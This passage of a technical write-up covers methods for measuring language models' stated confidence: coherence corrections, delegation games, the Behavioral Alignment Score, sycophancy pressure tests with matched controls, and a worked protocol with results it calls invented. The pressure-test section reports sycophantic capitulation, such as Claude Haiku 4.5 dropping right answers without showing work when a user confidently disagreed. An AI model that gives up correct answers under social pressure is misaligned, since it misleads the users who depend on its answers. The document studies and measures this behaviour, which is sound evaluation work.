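|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1869 (the model's answer) | 90% | 1 | 0.90 |
| It opened in 1871 | 50% | ½ | 0.25 |
| The opening took place in 1871 | 50% | ½ | 0.25 |
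| It opened in 1867 | 40% | 1 | 0.40 |
| It opened in November 1869 | 80% | 0 | 0 |

The total is 1.80, so the corrected confidence is 0.90 ÷ 1.80, or 50%. The formula never divides by less than 1, because a low total may mean only that the list leaves out the right answer. Without this limit, if a model gave 60% to its answer and 10% to the alternatives combined, the formula would raise its confidence to 86%.

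The tester has to ask about each claim in a separate prompt. A model that sees all the competing claims together can use simple arithmetic to make its confidence figures add up to 100%, which hides any inconsistency in the figures it would give separately.

On the trivia questions, the correction lowered Qwen3-8B's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.240 to 0.171 and raised its AUROC from 0.817 to 0.853. Averaging the corrected figure with sampling confidence improved them further, to 0.097 and 0.879. These results used P(True), which requires token probabilities. The method worked less well when Wang and Stengel-Eskin used only stated numbers. For GPT-4.1 on obscure facts, the averaged figure had a lower ECE than sampling confidence alone (0.161 against 0.220), but it was much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.605 against 0.750).

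Coherent numbers can still be wrong. A model that gives 100% to 1871 and zero to every other year has a total of exactly 1, even if 1871 is the wrong year. A total above 1 is not always irrational either, since each prompt mentions a different year and the model may treat the mention as weak evidence. The correction also assumes that the model inflates its confidence in all the claims equally. If it inflates its own answers more than the others, as several models do, the corrected confidence will still be too high.

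### Comparing a forecast with repeated attempts

A model can also predict its own behaviour, such as its chance of answering a question correctly. *Position* proposes scoring this prediction by having the model answer the question many times, then using a proper scoring rule to compare the prediction with the share of correct answers.

Suppose a model forecasts a 70% chance of answering a question correctly and is right in 8 of 20 attempts, or 40%. The squared difference is 0.09. A model with a true success rate of 70% would usually get between 10 and 18 right, so 8 is evidence against the forecast, but 11 would not be. Because 20 attempts can reveal only large errors, most of the evidence has to come from averaging over many questions.

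Testers can check some self-predictions without knowing the correct answers. They can ask a model how often it would repeat its answer, which of two requests it would refuse, or whether it would abstain if a mistake carried a ten-point penalty, and then observe what it does.

An accurate forecast doesn't prove that the model used internal information, since anyone can guess that a question about a minor footballer of the 1920s is harder than one about the capital of France. Researchers can check this by having a second model make the same forecasts about the first. If the second model does just as well, the first model's forecasts probably rely on how hard the questions look.

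### Inferring confidence from choices

Ackerman tests whether a model can use its own confidence without asking it to state that confidence. In the Delegate Game, the model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, and tries to maximise the number the team gets right. The prompt includes an earlier round that shows how good the teammate is. Ackerman also tests the model separately to see which questions it gets right by itself. A model that can use its own confidence should pass the questions it got wrong more often than those it got right.

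A model might also pass on questions that merely look hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for features such as the question's topic and length, human ratings of its difficulty and, for some models, the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. After these controls, the correlation between a model's success on a question and its choice to answer it never exceeded 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. The correlation between the spread of a model's token probabilities and its choice to answer reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose team did better than either member could have done alone.

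A model's choices also depend on its preferences. Most of the OpenAI models were reluctant to delegate, and some models hesitated even when the teammate had a perfect record. A tester who saw one of them answer every question might wrongly conclude that it was always confident. Varying the teammate's accuracy helps to avoid this mistake. If a model keeps a question when the teammate is right 60% of the time but passes it on when the teammate is right 80% of the time, its behaviour implies a confidence between 60% and 80%. Penalties for wrong answers can give a similar range, but only if the model responds to them, and the models in RiskEval hardly did.

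In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, the model sees a question it has answered before, but not its answer. Ackerman tells the model that the answer was wrong and asks for a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. Some answers change anyway, so Ackerman ran a control in which the model was told only that its answer had been lost in transmission. If a model changes 65% of its answers in the game and 30% in the control, it has achieved half of the possible improvement over the control: (65 − 30) ÷ (100 − 30). The best models achieved about half.

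### The Behavioral Alignment Score

Policy consistency compares a model's decisions with its stated confidence at a known penalty. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how useful stated confidence would be to people who tolerate different amounts of risk. Each imagined user has a threshold t and accepts an answer only if its stated confidence is at least t. Accepting a right answer earns 1 point, accepting a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), and rejecting an answer scores 0. For example, a user with a threshold of 80% loses 4 points for accepting a wrong answer.

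The Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) is the average over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with equal weight on each. If the model states confidence s, users with thresholds up to s accept the answer and the rest reject it. A right answer therefore scores s, and a wrong one scores

−∫₀ˢ t/(1 − t) dt = s + ln(1 − s)

If the true chance of being right is p, the expected score is

ps + (1 − p)[s + ln(1 − s)] = s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s)

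Its slope with respect to s is 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − s), which is positive when s is below p, zero when s equals p and negative when s is above p. The model therefore does best by stating p. Raising the report from 80% to 81% adds users whose thresholds lie between those figures, and they gain on average only if the chance of being right exceeds their threshold.

The quizzes that Tan and colleagues used to analyse training rewards work the same way. Weighting each threshold t by 2(1 − t) would turn BAS into Damani and colleagues' Brier-based reward. That weight falls as t rises, so BAS gives more weight to cautious users than their reward does.

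Log loss, another proper scoring rule, is −ln(s) for a right answer and −ln(1 − s) for a wrong one, so lower is better.

| Stated confidence | BAS if right | BAS if wrong | Log loss if right | Log loss if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.19 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.90 | −1.40 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.99 | −3.62 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

Log loss penalises 1% confidence in a right answer as much as 99% confidence in a wrong one. Under BAS, users only miss out on a point in the first case but lose 3.62 points in the second. But the two measures were highly correlated across the models tested, which were overconfident much more often than underconfident.

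BAS can also distinguish models with similar ECEs. On obscure facts, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium had ECEs of 0.681 and 0.688, but their BAS was −2.97 and −1.26. Llama gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 100%.

That sensitivity is also a weakness. A wrong answer given with 100% confidence would score minus infinity, so Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues cap confidence at 99.99%, where a wrong answer loses 8.21 points. A model that habitually writes "100%" instead of "99%" therefore loses more than twice as many points for each mistake, and the size of the loss depends on the cap. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) notes that a single mistake made at full confidence can dominate the score.

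A score near zero can also be misleading, because rejecting every answer scores zero. When Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's confidence to match its accuracy on obscure facts, its BAS rose from −3.86 to 0.001. The model was right only about 9% of the time on these questions, so after the adjustment users would reject nearly every answer. Despite its name, BAS doesn't measure how the model behaves. BAS assumes that users always follow the stated confidence, so a model that ignores its own confidence can still score well.

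### Pressure tests and their controls

A flip rate is the share of answers that change after a challenge. It includes cases where a model corrects a mistake, cases where it gives in, and changes that would have happened anyway. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, separated these in eleven recent models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They replayed conversations consisting of a question, an answer, one line of pushback and a request to answer again. In a matched control, they deleted the pushback and left everything else unchanged. The effect of the pushback is the flip rate with it minus the flip rate without it.

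On long arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers without any pushback. A plain flip rate would have counted all of these changes as giving way to pushback. This error is larger when the conversation starts from an answer the model rarely gives, because a second attempt will often return to its usual answer. A test should therefore start from the model's most common answer.

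The arithmetic problems have known answers, so Huang and Zhang could also tell corrections from errors. Under four of six civil challenges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed new calculations in 70% to 91% of its replies, up from 15% in the control, and most of those replies ended with the right answer. When a user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, Haiku changed 98% of the answers it gave without showing any work, and it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. The flip rate alone would not reveal this difference between the models.

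The results also depend on the kind of pressure. On 240 moral questions, Huang and Zhang compared users who stated the opposite view with users who only disputed the answer. The models' rankings under the two kinds of pushback were almost unrelated. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control after a fairly confident opposing opinion, but only 5 points more often after a mild dispute. For Haiku, the increases were 13 and 22 points.

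The effects were about 40 points larger on questions where the model's earlier verdicts had been fairly evenly split than on those where all 21 had agreed. A single average therefore depends on how many difficult cases the test includes. It also depends on the answer format, because pressure made many models more likely to say "no" however the question was worded. Asking both "Was the action wrong?" and "Was it acceptable?" reduces this bias but doesn't always remove it.

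Huang and Zhang measured verdicts, but studies that measure changes in confidence need the same control, which is to ask again without an argument. In Tran's experiment, arguing for a wrong answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence only about seven points more than asking again did.

### Errors that produce false findings

Ceiling effects can look like a psychological bias. If a model states 98% for almost everything, agreement can raise its confidence by at most two points, while disagreement can lower it by up to 98. On average, the model will appear to respond much more to criticism than to support. A ceiling can also hide a real relationship. In Ackerman's tests, reasoning models gave nearly all the probability to one option, leaving little variation to compare with their decisions. Harder questions help, and a study should report how many answers started at the maximum.

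Even when models report less than the maximum confidence, they tend to use only a few values. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B label film reviews as positive or negative. The model used only eight confidence values, and more than half of its reports were exactly 95%. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of its labels gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest. Reaching 98% required rejecting 39.7%, because there was no threshold in between.

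The area under the accuracy-rejection curve is a common summary score. The curve shows how accuracy on the remaining answers changes as a user rejects more of the least confident ones. If a model states only a few distinct confidence values, the curve has few real points, and the score depends on how the researcher joins them. A straight line assumes that accuracy improves gradually between thresholds, while a stepped line keeps accuracy the same until the next threshold a user could choose.

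Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and always states 95% confidence. We can then only accept all its answers, at 60% accuracy, or reject them all, which counts as 100% accuracy by convention. The area under a straight line between these two points is 0.80, even though the stated confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, while the area under a stepped line is 0.60.

The same thing happened with real data. On average across four classification tasks, sampling confidence from four runs ranked best of five methods with straight lines (0.808) and worst with steps (0.683). Token-probability confidence scored 0.723 either way. Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend steps. They also obtained a finer scale by averaging over the digits the model might have written, weighted by their token probabilities, but this only works when those probabilities are available.

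Asking for a confidence and a decision in the same reply, as Barkan and colleagues did, can make the two agree artificially. The way a tester asks can also change the stated confidence. On obscure facts, GPT-4o mini had a BAS of −3.86 when it gave its answer and confidence together and −0.94 when it gave its confidence in a separate step. Phi-4's score barely changed (−3.63 and −3.60). Testers should therefore collect reports and decisions in separate conversations, or at least try both orders.

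Sampling noise can also look like a real change in confidence. If a tester selects the answers with the highest confidence and asks about them again, their average confidence will usually fall, because some of the first numbers were high by chance. A control group chosen in the same way will show how large this fall is.

### A complete protocol on 200 questions

The questions should have short answers that are easy to mark, and the model should get about 70% of them right, to leave room for confidence to vary. The tester decides how to analyse the results before collecting them, then takes these steps for each question:

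1. Ask the question ten times in fresh conversations, with reasons. Keep one reply that gives the most common answer.
2. Continue from that reply and ask for a confidence from 0 to 100. Use two wordings, twice each, in separate copies of the conversation.
3. In a fresh conversation, ask for three rival answers. Then ask separately how likely the original answer and each rival are to be right.
4. In another fresh conversation, ask for the chance of answering the question correctly, before the model tries it.
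5. Return to the reply from step 1 and, without mentioning confidence, let the model submit or withhold its answer. Do this with penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer, against 1 point for a right one.
6. Return to one of the confidence reports from step 2. Ask for an answer, reasons and a confidence in the original answer. Do this once with no other text, once after saying that an adviser who is right 50% of the time thinks the answer is wrong, and once with an adviser who is right 70% of the time.

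This takes 26 calls per question, or 5,200 in all. Suppose the model uses only three confidence levels:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 120 | 96 | 80% |
| 80% | 50 | 32 | 64% |
| 60% | 30 | 12 | 40% |

The other invented results are:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of the ten runs that gave the most common answer | 84% |
| Average difference between repeats of one wording; between wordings | 2 points; 5 points |
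| Average total for the answer and its three rivals | 1.1 when the answer was right; 1.6 when it was wrong |
| Forecast before answering; actual success over ten runs | 83%; 65% |
| Answers submitted at penalties of 1, 3 and 9 | 196; 188; 184 |
| Fall in confidence: no pressure; 50% adviser; 70% adviser | 6; 24; 28 points |
| Changed answers, in the same order | 16; 40; 44 |
| Same answer and reasons, but confidence at least 10 points lower | 22; 78; 84 |

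The model is overconfident at every level. Its average confidence is 86%, its accuracy is 70% and its ECE is 0.16. Its AUROC is 0.66, so its confidence partly separates right answers from wrong ones. Its BAS is 0.27, worse than the 0.34 it would get by always stating 70%. Replacing the three levels with 80%, 64% and 40% would raise its BAS to 0.37, though the tester should check this on new questions. No confidence threshold would give a user 90% accuracy, because even the answers at 95% confidence are right only 80% of the time.

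The model gave its most common answer in 84% of runs, close to its average stated confidence. On average, then, stated confidence is a fair measure of how consistently the model answers, and much of its overconfidence comes from repeated mistakes. The two figures can still differ widely on individual questions, so the tester should also compare them for each question.

Changing the wording moved confidence by 5 points on average, compared with 2 points when the same wording was repeated. The confidence levels are 15 or 20 points apart, so at most a third of the answers changed level.

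The totals of the model's stated confidence across rival answers show that some of the numbers are too high, especially when the model is wrong. Dividing each number by the total would therefore lower the model's confidence in wrong answers more than in right ones.

The forecasts were 18 points too high, a larger gap than chance would explain with 200 questions. The model overestimates its accuracy even before it has answered, so a bias towards its own answer can't be the only cause.

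If the model acted on its stated confidence, it would submit 200 answers at a penalty of 1, 170 at 3 and 120 at 9. It submitted nearly all of them at every penalty, and the difference between 188 and 184 submissions could be chance. Suppose the 16 answers it withheld at the highest penalty all had 60% confidence, and ten of them were wrong. Stated confidence would then predict submission with an AUROC of 0.96, much better than the 0.66 with which it predicts correctness, but policy consistency would be only 68%. The model would score 134 − 50 × 9 = −316 points. Following its stated confidence would score 96 − 24 × 9 = −120, and withholding everything would score 0. Not following its stated confidence lost the model 196 points, and it would have lost the other 120 through overconfidence even if it had followed the rule.

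Simply asking the model again lowered its confidence by 6 points. Beyond that, the 50% adviser lowered it by 18 points and the 70% adviser by 22. Under Bayes' rule, an adviser who is right half the time should have no effect. The 70% adviser should lower confidence by about 11 points from the model's stated levels, or about 18 if the model started from its actual accuracy at each level. Most of the fall was therefore a response to being contradicted, and only 4 points depended on how reliable the adviser was. Changed answers followed the same pattern. The model changed 24 more answers than in the control with the 50% adviser, and 28 more with the 70% adviser.

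For the last row, which counts the bare drops in the two-by-two table of confidence and reasons, two people compare the reasons before and after without seeing the confidence. Some of the 84 bare drops after the 70% adviser's objection could be justified responses to a reliable adviser. But 78 occurred after the objection from an adviser no better than chance, so reliability can explain very few of the 84.
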